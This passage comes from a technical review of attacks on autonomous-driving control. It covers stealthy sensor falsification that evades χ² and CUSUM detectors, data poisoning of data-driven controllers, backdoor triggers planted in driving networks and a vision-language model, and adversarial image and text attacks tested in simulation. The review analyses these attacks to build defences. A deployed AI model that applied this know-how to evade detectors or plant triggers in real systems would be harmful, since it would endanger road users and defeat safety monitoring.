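### Why faster convergence can help the attacker

In the attack that Khazraei and colleagues analyse, the controller and the detector receive sensor data consistent with the motion of an imaginary car. At first this motion differs slightly from normal driving, and that difference is the detector's only evidence of the attack. The controller corrects the difference as it would any other deviation, so the evidence disappears sooner when the closed loop converges faster.

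If the initial difference is r and each step multiplies it by a, the squared differences add up to r²/(1 − a²), which is about 50r² for a = 0.99 and 5.3r² for a = 0.9. For Gaussian noise, the divergence is proportional to this sum, so the faster loop, with a = 0.9, leaves about a tenth as much evidence of the attack. A stability proof certifies quick convergence, so a controller with a better certificate can also make attacks harder to detect. This dependence on the controller arises in nonlinear loops. Earlier work found that the design of stealthy and harmful attacks does not depend on the controller when both the plant and the controller are linear.

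The real car's deviation does not appear in the falsified data, so the controller does not correct it, and it develops as it would in open loop, without feedback. An inverted pendulum, the other test case used by Khazraei and colleagues, falls faster and faster. A car drifts more gently, because its heading error persists and the offset grows in proportion to time. At 25 metres per second, a heading error of 0.01 radians moves the car sideways at 0.25 metres per second and uses up the 0.85 metres of clearance from the earlier example in 3.4 seconds.

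A plant that returned to its target without feedback would limit the damage. Khazraei and colleagues expect that such open-loop stability can protect a system, but they leave the proof to later work. A car does not return to its target lane position without feedback, so it depends on its measurements.

The quality of the perception network also affects how well an attack can be hidden. In the theorem for modular designs, the bound on the evidence grows with the perception error bound and with the time the attack needs. If perception errors are large, the attacker may therefore have no guarantee of staying undetected, but such errors also make the car drive worse when there is no attack.

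### The lane-keeping simulation

Khazraei and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car travelling at 25 metres per second. A learned controller received camera images and a noisy heading measurement, and a second network extracted the offset from the images for the detectors. The two detectors, χ² and CUSUM, each had a 5 percent false-alarm rate per 0.01-second step. The attack pushed the car to the left or right of the road, as intended. Over 1,000 runs, the average alarm rate during the attack was the same as before it.

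This is good evidence that two standard detectors can miss the attack, but it does not show that every detector would. The theorem does not show this for the example either. Inserting the paper's values for noise, convergence and the initial falsification into the theorem's formula gives an ε of at least 0.84. A detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate could then catch 89 percent of attacks without contradicting the theorem.

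The theorem also requires the learned controller to be close enough to linear for the speed at which the loop converges, and the simulation may not meet this condition. The paper reports a value of 0.0106 against a limit of 0.032, but multiplying its published constants gives about 0.032, so the condition is borderline at best. Because the theorem's bounds are loose, the attack may still be much harder to detect than they indicate. The simulation supports the theory, but it has not been shown to satisfy all of the theorem's conditions.

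### What the attacker has to know and reach

The theorems assume that the attacker fully knows the plant's dynamics, but not the distribution of the noise. Khazraei and colleagues defend this as a worst-case assumption. The assumption excludes few attackers in lane keeping at constant speed, because a simple model describes the car's sideways motion well. Nonlinear plants are harder to attack, because the attacker also needs an accurate running estimate of the state to conceal the attack almost perfectly. Without one, the attacker has to accept a smaller effect or a higher risk of detection. In the pendulum simulation, the residual grew as the attacker's estimate became less accurate.

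The access requirement is more restrictive. The false images have to fit the car's supposed motion from frame to frame, and Khazraei and colleagues acknowledge that physical spoofing may not achieve this. In that case, the attacker has to change the images in software, and may have to falsify other sensors consistently, such as the heading sensor in the simulation. The paper cites cases of people installing custom firmware on Hyundai and Tesla systems as evidence that such access is possible. Those cases show that outsiders can alter a vehicle's software, but not that they can convincingly replace a camera stream while the car drives.

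The simulated car also had no lidar, satellite receiver or second camera. If a real car has a position sensor that the attacker cannot tamper with, the drift appears in that sensor's readings, and the stealth result no longer applies. The theorems give sufficient conditions for an attack to exist, so a car that does not meet them may still be vulnerable.

Some defences actively probe the system for evidence of an attack. In watermarking, the controller adds a small secret variation to its commands and checks whether the measurements respond. A replayed recording does not respond. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, calls watermarking the standard answer to undetectable false data, but notes that the monitor must control an actuator. Watermarking also fails against false data that respond to the commands as a real car would. *Zonotope-Based Active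 Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the dynamics, the controller and the alarm threshold. Its defence uses a set of sensors that the attacker cannot falsify.

### How many sensors a car needs to correct the rest

Secure state estimation assumes only that the attacker can falsify at most s sensors, in any way and by any amount, and that the set of attacked sensors stays fixed. No particular sensor has to be trustworthy. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) justifies the fixed set on the grounds that gaining control of a sensor takes a long time compared with the fraction of a second over which the car estimates its state, and that an attacker who has gained control is likely to keep it.

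A state is observable if a model of the plant and a short history of commands and measurements determine it. The central theorem for linear plants without noise is that the car can correct any s falsified sensors exactly when its state remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed. The survey credits this result to Fawzi and colleagues and to Shoukry and Tabuada.

The factor of two arises because two candidate states can each conflict with a different set of s sensors. Suppose states x and x′ each fit the readings of all but at most s sensors. Then all but at most 2s sensors fit both, and if those remaining sensors determine the state, x and x′ are the same. Conversely, if removing some set of 2s sensors leaves the state undetermined, two different states produce the same readings on the rest. An attacker who falsifies s of those 2s sensors can then make both states fit the data, and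 no algorithm can determine which is true.

Suppose at most one source of lane-position data is false. Each source needs to measure only the offset, because successive offsets and the model of the car's motion determine the heading.

| Independent position sources | Sources left after removing one | Sources left after removing two | What the car can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | Nothing about its offset |
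| 2 | 1 | 0 | That one source is false, if they disagree |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Its true offset |

If an attacker can control at most one source, two sources are enough to detect a false report but not to correct it. When the camera reports that the car is centred and a lidar matched to a map reports an offset of 0.9 metres, one of them is false, but the car could be either in the middle of its lane or 5 centimetres over the line. If a satellite receiver also reports 0.9 metres, that offset is correct, because the two matching sources cannot both be false. If the attacker can control two sources, the car would need five, because with only three the matching pair could be the false one.

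The car in the lane-keeping simulation belongs in the first row because, without the camera, its heading sensor can detect changes in the offset but not the offset itself. The stealth theorem and the correction theorem do not conflict, because they apply to attackers with different access.

Sensor noise makes the recovered state approximate. Suppose one of three sources is false and each correct source is accurate to within 0.2 metres. Any two sources include at least one correct one, so an offset that fits two readings lies within 0.2 metres of a correct reading, which is itself within 0.2 metres of the truth. The attacker can therefore mislead the car by at most 0.4 metres, which a safety filter can allow for. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for nonlinear plants whose model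 is slightly inaccurate. If correct sensors locate the state within a ball of radius δ, every plausible state lies within 4δ of the true one.

### Safety for every plausible state

A car with only two position sources cannot identify its true offset, but it may not need the offset to stay safe. Secure safety filters, proposed in 2025, look for a command that is safe for every plausible state. With p sensors, of which at most s are false, the filter takes every group of p − s sensors and computes the state that the group's recent readings imply. It discards the result if the readings contradict each other or the plant model. At least one group contains only correct sensors, so the true state is always among those that remain. The filter projects these states forward to the present and then works like an ordinary safety filter, except that its command must satisfy the barrier function inequality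 for every one of them.

In the earlier car-following example, both cars travel at 20 metres per second. If the radar reports a gap of 20 metres and the camera 28, the inequality allows no acceleration at the smaller gap and up to 4 metres per second squared at the larger. The filter applies the stricter limit and allows no acceleration. The attacker gains nothing by overstating the gap, as long as one correct sensor remains.

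A steering filter may have no such compromise. If one source places the car 0.8 metres left of centre and another 0.8 metres right, the first may require steering right and the second steering left, which leaves the filter no permitted command. Tan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the state stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed, assuming that the model is exact and the safe set has a valid barrier function. If the state stays observable only after the removal of any s sensors, safety is guaranteed provided that the filter always finds a permitted command.

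*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) calls an attack "severe" when it corrupts so many sensors that the car cannot recover a unique state. It derives conditions under which a linear plant can still stay safe. Under some attacks no controller can guarantee safety, because the plausible states require incompatible actions.

### Tests on a drone and a simulated vehicle

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested the method on a quadrotor drone. They gave the filter two copies of the drone's position and velocity in each horizontal direction, eight measurements in all, and assumed that at most one was false. If the two copies of a position differ, the filter has no third copy to show which is false, as in the second row of the table.

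In simulation, the drone flew between four points that lay 0.3 metres inside the boundary of a 12-metre square. Tan and colleagues falsified one position measurement by holding it constant, scaling it, adding noise or shifting it by 0.5 metres. An ordinary safety filter let the drone leave the square when the measurement was held constant or scaled, but kept it inside when the measurement was noisy or shifted. After they switched on the secure filter in the two failed cases, the drone returned to the square and resumed its route.

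A real drone in a 6-metre square behaved much the same, except that a larger shift of 1.5 metres also took it outside under the ordinary filter. The secure filter kept the drone inside, though it flew more cautiously on one side.

The hardware test was easier than a real attack in one important way, because the second set of measurements was an exact copy of the first and only the attack could make the two differ. Independent sensors drift and lag differently, and the filter would have to distinguish those differences from falsification. The attack also entered in software, between the state estimator and the controller. Tan and colleagues plan to test independent estimators and physical attacks on sensors.

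The filter's guarantee also depends on its always finding a permitted command, which the paper describes as difficult to verify in advance. When the filter found none, the drone received a command to stop moving. Hovering is a reasonable fallback for a drone, but a car at 25 metres per second needs time and road to stop, and it has to stay in its lane while braking, even though its position measurements are in doubt.

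Tan, Ong and colleagues tested the nonlinear version on a model closer to a car, a simulated unicycle with a position, a heading and commands for speed and turning. Any three of its five sensors determine its state, except in special cases such as standing still. An attacker falsified two sensors. When a remote controller relied on those two, its data showed the vehicle on its planned path while the vehicle left a 6-metre-wide safe band. With the secure filter, which used all five sensors and a quarter of a second of history, the vehicle stayed inside the band. Correcting two false sensors in every case would require the state to remain observable after losing any four sensors, so this is an example of safety without a general guarantee of recovering the true state.

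### Cost and conservatism

Trying every group of sensors takes little time on a small system like the drone, whose filter had to check eight groups. But the number of groups rises to 462 with 11 sensors, up to five of them falsified, and to about 30 million with 30 sensors, ten of them falsified. No known method is fast in every case, which is also true of verifying a neural network.

In their paper on computationally efficient filters, Tan and colleagues avoid the enumeration by splitting a linear plant into simpler parts, each with its own pattern of motion. Every sensor that can observe a part gives a value for it, and the filter keeps the values that enough sensors support. The filter then assumes the most dangerous value for every part at once, even if that combination could not occur. In a simulation with five of 11 sensors falsified, the plant left the safe set under the main controller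 alone but stayed inside with the fast filter and with two slower, exact ones. The fast filter kept the plant farther from the boundary than the exact filters did and changed the commands more.

Those tests left out measurement noise and gave each state variable its own command, which ensured that a safe command always existed. A car, however, has to control its position, heading and speed with only steering and pedals. Computing time is also unlikely to be the main obstacle for a car with only a few independent position sources.

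An attacker can exploit the filter's caution to make the car brake unnecessarily. Suppose the true gap in the car-following example is 20 metres and the attacker makes the camera report 12. Both gaps are plausible, so the filter uses the smaller one and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The car keeps its distance from the car ahead, as guaranteed, but the safe set does not account for the distance to the car behind. The earlier car-following results showed that a line of cars may amplify such braking. A third independent source could reduce unnecessary braking as well as danger, because the filter could then reject the false gap.

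If the attacker falsifies more than s sensors, engineers cannot rely on the filter for even partial protection. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* observes that the accuracy of a recovered state may decline gradually while the safety guarantee fails abruptly. With three position sources and s = 1, two false sources that match will outvote the correct one. The filter then keeps the false position inside the lane without constraining the true position.

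### Sensors that share a weakness

In these theorems, s is a number of sensors, but a single intrusion can affect several at once. Suppose a car treats three cameras, a lidar and a satellite receiver as five position sources, which would be enough to correct two false ones. If all three cameras send their images through one computer, an attacker who controls that computer controls three of the five sources. If the cameras then report that the car is centred while the lidar and the receiver correctly report an offset of 0.9 metres, a majority vote picks the false position.

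The engineer should therefore count the cameras as one source, because one attack can falsify them all. The vote then becomes two to one for the correct position. But the lidar also needs a map to convert its measurements into a lane position, and the satellite receiver may need the same map. If they share it, one falsified map can corrupt both, and the car has only two independent sources. Sensor fusion creates similar dependencies. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* treats an estimated quantity as compromised if any sensor contributing to it is under attack, so an offset computed from camera and lidar together cannot be used to check the camera.

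Even cameras with separate computers and wiring share a weakness, because one false lane line can mislead them all, just as one object can fool two copies of a network. The theorem still applies if the engineer counts the cameras as one source, but it provides no way to determine that they should be counted this way.

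## Corrupted training data and controllers designed from data

The theorems on falsified sensors assume that the engineer has a correct model of the plant and that the attack begins once the car is driving. But many engineers fit the model to recorded drives, and some design the controller directly from the recordings. An attacker who changes the recordings can then invalidate the guarantee before the car moves. Data poisoning is the corruption, before deployment, of data used to build a model or controller.

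### Designing a controller without a model

For a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), engineers traditionally estimate the matrices A and B from an experiment and then design a controller for them. Direct data-driven control skips the estimate. The engineer applies a varied series of commands and stores three tables: the states X₋, the commands U and the states that followed, X₊. In a linear plant, any weighted combination of recorded transitions is also a possible transition. The engineer therefore looks for a matrix of weights G with

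X₋G = I and UG = K.

The controller u = Kx then gives the closed loop A + BK = X₊G, whose right side contains only recorded numbers and the chosen weights. A semidefinite program can search for G and a Lyapunov function together, so the engineer obtains a controller and its stability certificate without computing A or B.

The commands used to collect the data have to vary enough to excite every part of the plant's motion. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum length for such an experiment. For a lane-keeping model with four states and one steering command, the minimum is nine samples.

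Real recordings contain noise, so many plants fit them. The engineer assumes a bound on the noise and looks for one controller that provably stabilises every plant consistent with the recordings under that bound. These plants make up the uncertainty set, so the data determine which plants the proof covers.

### A valid certificate for the wrong car

A plant with one state shows what can go wrong. Let

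x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k),

where x is a car's offset from the lane centre in metres and u is the sideways speed that the controller commands for the next half second. The true values, which the engineer does not know, are a = 1 and b = 0.5. The engineer runs two tests, each starting 1 metre to the left. With no command, the car is still 1 metre out after half a second. With a command of −1 metre per second, it ends at 0.5 metres.

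Weights of −1 and 2 on the two tests satisfy X₋G = 1 and give K = −2. The closed loop multiplies the offset by −1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0 at each step, so the car returns to the centre in half a second. If noise changes each final offset by at most 2 centimetres, this multiplier can be wrong by at most 0.02 × (1 + 2) = 0.06. The certificate therefore guarantees that at most 6 percent of the offset remains after each step.

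Suppose an attacker changes the second final offset in the file from 0.5 to 0.9 metres. The same calculation now gives weights of −9 and 10, a gain of K = −10, and again a factor of 0, but with an error of at most 0.38. For every plant that fits the altered file, V = x² falls to 14 percent or less of its value at each step. The certificate is mathematically correct, but the real car does not fit the altered file. Its actual factor is 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. A car that starts 10 centimetres left of centre is 40 centimetres to the right after half a second and 1.6 metres to the left after one second.

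The damage in this example depends on which certified controller the engineer picks. The falsified file also certifies K = −2, which works perfectly on the true car, and a more cautious engineer could have chosen it.

### Small changes to the recordings

Russo and Proutiere (2021) describe *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* as, to their knowledge, the first analysis of such attacks. Their attacker knows the design method but not the plant, and may change the recorded inputs and outputs only within set limits.

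The first attack was on virtual reference feedback tuning, in which the engineer specifies a desired response and fits the controller's parameters to the recordings so that the loop approximates that response. The method does not guarantee stability. The plant was a simulated flexible transmission, and the controller had six parameters. There were two datasets of 512 samples each, one from a brief step in the input and the other from random input, which excites the plant much more thoroughly. Random changes amounting to 20 percent of the input had little effect, but deliberately chosen changes often made the loop unstable.

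| Change to inputs | Change to outputs | Unstable loops, step input | Unstable loops, random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 19.8% | 54.7% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 88.9% |

Engineers normally want exciting data because it helps them identify the plant better. Here, exciting data made the larger attacks far more destructive, but when the attacker changed the outputs by only 1 percent, the attack did more damage with the less exciting data. The attacks were designed to increase the method's fitting error, not to cause instability, so the table does not show the worst an attacker could do with either dataset.

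Russo and Proutiere also derive a bound that suggests the opposite, that an attack of a given size can change the controller's parameters less when the data are more exciting. But one step of the proof wrongly assumes that two matrices cannot cancel each other. They can when the attacker changes the outputs, so the proof holds only for attacks on the inputs alone. The experiments therefore show that exciting data can help an attacker, but not that they generally do.

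With the inputs intact, the loop almost never became unstable, so Russo and Proutiere suggest strict integrity checks on the input data. Their second test, on a simulated chemical batch reactor with four states, casts doubt on this as a general defence. It used a design method based on A + BK = X₊G. Very small changes to the inputs destabilised the loop, which was more fragile when the controller was designed from 50 samples than from 15. In preliminary runs, output changes of at most 0.001 were also enough to destabilise it.

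### When every certified controller fails

Digge and colleagues prove that an attacker who can rewrite the entire stored record of states can leave the engineer no safe choice of controller. The attacker does not need to know A, B or the synthesis method, and leaves the inputs unchanged. The engineer may use any method that produces a linear controller u = Kx, as long as K stabilises the plant that the data describe. The theorem assumes a linear, controllable plant, full state measurements and sufficiently varied inputs.

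Suppose the falsified data describe a plant with A + δI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix. If |δ| ≥ 2, every controller that stabilises this apparent plant destabilises the real one. This is because the eigenvalues of the apparent closed loop, A + δI + BK, all have magnitudes below 1. Each eigenvalue of the real loop, A + BK, equals one of these minus δ, so its magnitude is greater than |δ| − 1, which is at least 1.

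In the one-state example, δ = −2 makes the true a = 1 look like −1. The only gains consistent with the data are then between 0 and 4, all of which steer the real car away from the lane centre and make its offset grow by a factor between 1 and 3 at each step. For |δ| < 2, Digge and colleagues prove that at least one controller stabilises both the true plant and the apparent one. They leave open whether a smaller shift could succeed if it affected some directions of motion more than others.

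In a test of the theorem on the same batch reactor, with 15 samples and δ = −2, the synthesis program reported success, but the real state then grew exponentially. The attack also worked with measurement noise of up to 0.05, although heavier noise required a larger shift.

Digge and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect because the falsified record can be a consistent trajectory of a possible plant. For a car, though, that plant would look absurd. At 50 samples a second, a car's lane-keeping state hardly changes between samples, so the eigenvalues of A are close to 1. A shift of −2 moves them close to −1, which describes an unsteered car whose offset switches sides 50 times a second. An engineer who estimated A would notice at once. Digge and colleagues point out that estimating a model provides a natural opportunity for such checks, which direct methods give up. Estimating a model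 just for this check takes little computation, but it catches only implausible plants. It would miss the falsified file in the one-state example, which describes a believable car that responds weakly to steering.

### Larger noise sets

An engineer can try to guard against falsified data by assuming more noise. In the one-state example, raising the noise bound from 2 to 10 centimetres defeats the first attack, because the falsified data then also fit a car on which steering has no effect, so no gain can be certified. The larger bound also weakens the guarantee for unfalsified data. Up to 30 percent of the offset may remain after each step, instead of 6 percent.

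The attacker can respond with a larger falsification. If the file gives the second final offset as 1.5 metres, steering appears to work backwards. Even with the 10-centimetre bound, the data then certify K = 2, with a guarantee that the offset will at least halve at each step. On the real car it doubles. To cover this falsification, the engineer would need a noise bound of 1 metre, but with a bound of 0.5 metres or more, even the unfalsified tests certify no controller. Larger noise sets therefore protect only against small falsifications, and the engineer has to decide in advance how large a falsification to allow for.

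### Data provenance

Provenance means knowing where data came from and whether anyone has changed them since. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) analyses a linear plant without noise. The engineer keeps the inputs and some outputs in storage protected by encryption, authentication or physical security, but an attacker may change the remaining outputs in any way.

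Under these assumptions, no test on the dataset alone can reliably detect poisoning, because the same numbers could be an accurate record of one plant or a falsified record of another. Extra sensors do not remove this ambiguity, even if the engineer knows how many records are false. In the earlier result, three independent position sources could correct one false source because the engineer knew what each source measured. An engineer who knows that three records describe the same offset can still compare them, but that knowledge is already part of a model.

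Shinohara and colleagues also prove that the unprotected data cannot improve any worst-case guarantee, because for any plant that fits the protected data, some attack would explain the unprotected data. For the same reason, the engineer cannot certify a hard limit on an output whose record is unprotected. They conclude that protected storage should include every output with a hard safety limit. For lane keeping, this means the recorded offset.

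One proposed method recovers the unprotected records using clean measurements from the running plant. Its controller uses a form of predictive control that combines recorded trajectories instead of simulating a model. It starts with only the protected data and adds small random variations to its commands. Once the new measurements are varied enough, it learns how the unprotected outputs depend on the protected ones and reconstructs most of the original record. From then on, it performs as well as a controller with a perfect model.

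Until the recovery is complete, the controller does not enforce limits on the unprotected outputs, so a car whose offset record was unprotected could leave its lane. Recovery also requires the protected outputs to determine the full state, so heading and turning rate alone could not restore a falsified offset record. Finally, it requires genuine measurements from the running plant, so it does not cover an attacker who also controls a sensor.

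Secure storage also cannot prevent attacks that corrupt data before it is stored. A digital signature can prove that a file has not changed since a particular car signed it, but not that the car's sensor readings were accurate. A company that trains on drives uploaded by customers would need evidence that the recordings are accurate as well as evidence that the files are unaltered.

### Validation on independent data

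A fresh test would immediately expose the first falsification in the one-state example. According to the falsified file, a command of −1 metre per second brings the car from 1 metre to 0.9 metres, but the car ends at 0.5 metres. For a linear plant, a short set of sufficiently varied tests can check the whole response, because A and B determine how the plant responds to every command. Of these defences, validation probably gives the most protection for the effort in a small linear system.

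Checking the data against a second experiment requires separate instruments and storage, because a compromised computer that records both experiments can produce false data that agree. The engineer should also collect the data under a human driver or a trusted older controller, since the new controller may be dangerous. However, a neural network that behaves correctly on one set of images may behave incorrectly on others, and attackers can exploit this.

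### Responses planted in driving models

Poisoned training data can give a network a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears, and then responds as the attacker intended. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such backdoors in closed loop in the MetaDrive simulator. They trained driving agents by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded drives instead of new trial and error, and poisoned 10 percent of the data. The trigger was a coordinated manoeuvre by two nearby cars, and the planted response was a sudden left turn.

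With the algorithm that suited these tasks best, poisoned agents failed to reach their destination in 56 to 100 percent of drives with the trigger, depending on the manoeuvre and the map. Without the trigger, neither the poisoned agents nor the clean agent ever failed on the easy maps. On the hard maps, the poisoned agents failed in 21 to 33 percent of drives without the trigger, compared with 18 percent for the clean agent, so the poisoning had some visible effect even then. The attack did not work on the hard maps against an agent trained by simple imitation, which failed about as often with the trigger as without it.

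Chen and colleagues tested two defences applied during training. Smoothing the recorded trajectories reduced failures from 100 percent to between 21 and 31 percent when the planted response was sudden braking, but failures stayed at 100 percent when it was a left turn. The second defence, which limited the influence of each training example and added noise to the updates, prevented no failures with either response.

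These agents received a list of numbers describing the car and its surroundings, not camera images. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) studied a model closer to those now in development. VaViM is a video world model, which predicts the next frames of a driving video, and a second network, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation to plan the car's path. Shuai and colleagues poisoned only VaViM's training data, so that when an oncoming delivery rider in yellow appeared, it would predict a road without the rider.

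| Result | Clean model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider absent from the predicted video | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planned path continues when the car should yield | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both failures together | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |
| Path error on ordinary clips (lower is better) | 37.2 | 33.7 | 33.8 |

The planning network had learned only from clean data, but it planned for the empty road that the video model predicted. The response was fairly specific to the trigger. With the 5 percent model, a rider in blue produced both failures in 24.6 percent of cases. Shuai and colleagues compared planned paths on recorded clips and did not let the model drive, so their figures are not collision rates. A real car would receive new images as it approached the rider and might still brake. The effect was weaker when the rider appeared in only some of the input frames,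 which suggests that the response depends on what the camera captures from moment to moment.

A planted response can also cause harm without changing the content of an answer. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on Qwen2-VL, a network that answers questions about images. A reflection in the image made the answers excessively long, while the attack had little effect on accuracy for normal inputs. If a car waits for such an answer before acting, the wait uses up the car's delay margin. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes planted responses in driving agents of this kind as largely unexplored. In robotics, *BadVLA* (2025) found that one visual trigger could disrupt many tasks with little loss of performance on clean inputs.

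### Why test scores miss a trigger

A test score is an average over the test set. Shuai and colleagues' validation set has 6,019 clips. If a trigger occurred in one ordinary clip in 10,000, a set of that size would have a better than even chance of containing none. Even if one did appear and the model failed on it, the failure rate would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points. In the table, the poisoned models score slightly better on ordinary clips than the clean one, so an engineer choosing by that score would choose a poisoned model. An error bound calibrated on ordinary drives also fails to reflect how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

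A larger test set helps only if it contains the trigger, which the attacker chooses and the engineer does not know. Testing many unusual objects and manoeuvres may still miss it, because a trigger can be a combination of ordinary events, as in the study with two nearby cars.

The destabilisation theorem of Digge and colleagues does not describe this kind of attack, because it concerns a linear controller that fails from almost every starting state. A competent test drive would reveal that failure, while a network that fails only when a trigger appears can drive well for years. The attacker in the theorem also rewrites the whole state record, whereas the driving studies poisoned between 2.5 and 10 percent of the training data. The recovery method of Shinohara and colleagues does not carry over either, because it needs a fixed linear relation between protected and unprotected outputs, and no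 such relation connects a car's speed and heading to its camera's pixels.

But the argument about worst-case guarantees does not depend on linearity. If an attacker can change unprotected recordings without limit, those recordings cannot support a guarantee about a large network either. Developers who applied this strictly would have to discard most driving video from outside sources. In practice, they have to assume some limit on the poisoned share of the data, and in the BadDreamer experiments a share of 2.5 percent was enough for the attack to succeed.

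A safety filter can limit the damage even if no one has found the trigger. As with other missed obstacles, this works only if the filter's obstacle detector does not rely on the poisoned network.

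## Attack experiments in simulation and on vehicles

The BadDreamer experiments were open-loop tests, which feed recorded data to a network and score its output. The output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a simulated or real vehicle, and the camera takes the next image from the vehicle's new position. Stability and safety proofs concern the vehicle's motion, which only a closed-loop test measures.

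### Open-loop and closed-loop results

*BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why open-loop scores can be too favourable. A car that has drifted receives images unlike those in the training data, and one wrong output can lead to the next. But feedback can also make an error less harmful than its open-loop score suggests.

If the earlier lane-keeping loop has a quickness of q = 1 per second and another sensor measures the sideways speed correctly, a 2-metre error in the camera's offset for a tenth of a second moves the car about 7 centimetres, and the car then returns. If the same error appears in one image out of ten, it averages 0.2 metres, and the car stays about 0.2 metres off centre for as long as the attack lasts. An open-loop test would give every altered image the same bad score in both cases.

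A small error does more harm if it grows with the car's offset. Suppose the network outputs an offset a fifth as large as the true one, on the wrong side of the lane centre. When the car is 10 centimetres to the left, the error is only 12 centimetres. The controller then steers further left, and after about 23 seconds the car is 0.85 metres from the centre and touching the line.

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of altering camera images in both open and closed loop. They attacked SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that takes images and text and outputs driving actions. In open loop, an attack counted as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. In closed loop, SimLingo drove ten routes in the CARLA simulator while the attack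 altered one image in ten.

| Attack | Open-loop success, daytime | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes where the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| PGD (repeated small steps) | 95.5% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 2.4 | 70% |
| AFM (the new method) | 87.1% | 17.3% | 40.1% | 1.5 | 60% |
| FGSM (one step) | 79.5% | 42.3% | 15.0% | 2.7 | 70% |
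| PerC-AL (limits visible colour change) | 71.4% | 10.6% | 26.1% | 1.4 | 50% |
| DiffAttack (uses an image generator) | 60.0% | 5.1% | 18.6% | 0.6 | 70% |
| NCF (shifts colours) | 32.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

NCF had by far the lowest success rate in open loop, but in closed loop it kept the car from setting off on every route, and so caused no collisions. Zeng and colleagues call such freezing a low-severity threat. That is reasonable for a car that fails to set off, but a car that stopped in a motorway lane would be a serious hazard. FGSM let the car travel furthest and caused the most collisions, so the ranking of the attacks depends on whether they are judged by distance travelled or by collisions, as well as on whether the test is open or closed loop.

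The attacker also has more time in a simulator than on a road. AFM needs about 6.8 seconds to alter one image on a fast graphics card, and a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 170 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is too slow to alter every image of a live 30 Hz video. Even altering one image in ten would require three a second. The researchers suggest printing the changes on physical objects instead, but they have tested the attack only digitally.

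AFM also needs access to the part of the target network that processes images. Zeng and colleagues describe it as close to an attack without inside knowledge, because images altered for one network can also fool another, but the evidence for this is weak. Images that AFM altered for SimLingo succeeded against a second driving network, TransFuser, in only 12.8 percent of cases. Images it altered for TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 46.7 percent of cases, but all six attacks scored between 45 and 51 percent in this direction. Such similar results from very different methods suggest that SimLingo may fail on many altered images, however the attacker chose the changes. A control test with random noise of the same strength would settle this.

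### Lane centring under a road patch

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) ran an early closed-loop test of both an attack and a defence, using the then-current version of openpilot. The attack was a patch on the road that a human driver would take for dirt. In a simulator at 20 metres per second, the patch pushed the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, more than the 0.735 metres needed to leave the lane.

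The cause lay partly in a planner rule that was meant to handle uncertainty but increased the effect of the attack. The planner averaged the left lane line, the right lane line and a path predicted by the network, giving more weight to those with higher confidence scores. Confidence in both lane lines fell over the patch, so the planner relied more on the predicted path, which the patch had bent.

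Jiao and colleagues used the same drop in confidence as an alarm. When confidence fell below a threshold, their system ran a second network 20 times per image, with a different random fifth of its neurons switched off each time, and used the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. The planner then steered between cautious estimates of the two lane lines. The system also reused the most confident of the last seven perception results, which covered 0.35 seconds, and braked if the car was going too fast.

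With these changes the car deviated by 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane. This was 55 to 91 percent less than without them, depending on where the patch lay and how much of it the attacker could alter. In a simpler test, which combined recorded motorway images with a model of the car's motion, the deviation fell by 67 percent from more than 1.5 metres.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because openpilot has since replaced the planner that Jiao and colleagues modified. But the idea of planning more cautiously when perception is uncertain does not depend on that planner's design.

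### Corrupted text in a reasoning model

Some recent driving models also accept text, such as navigation commands, which gives attackers another input to manipulate. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Both write a short explanation, such as slowing down to keep a distance from the car ahead, and then output a path. The attacker could only garble the input text by changing capitals, scrambling words or altering characters, much as a faulty speech recogniser might. The camera images stayed correct.

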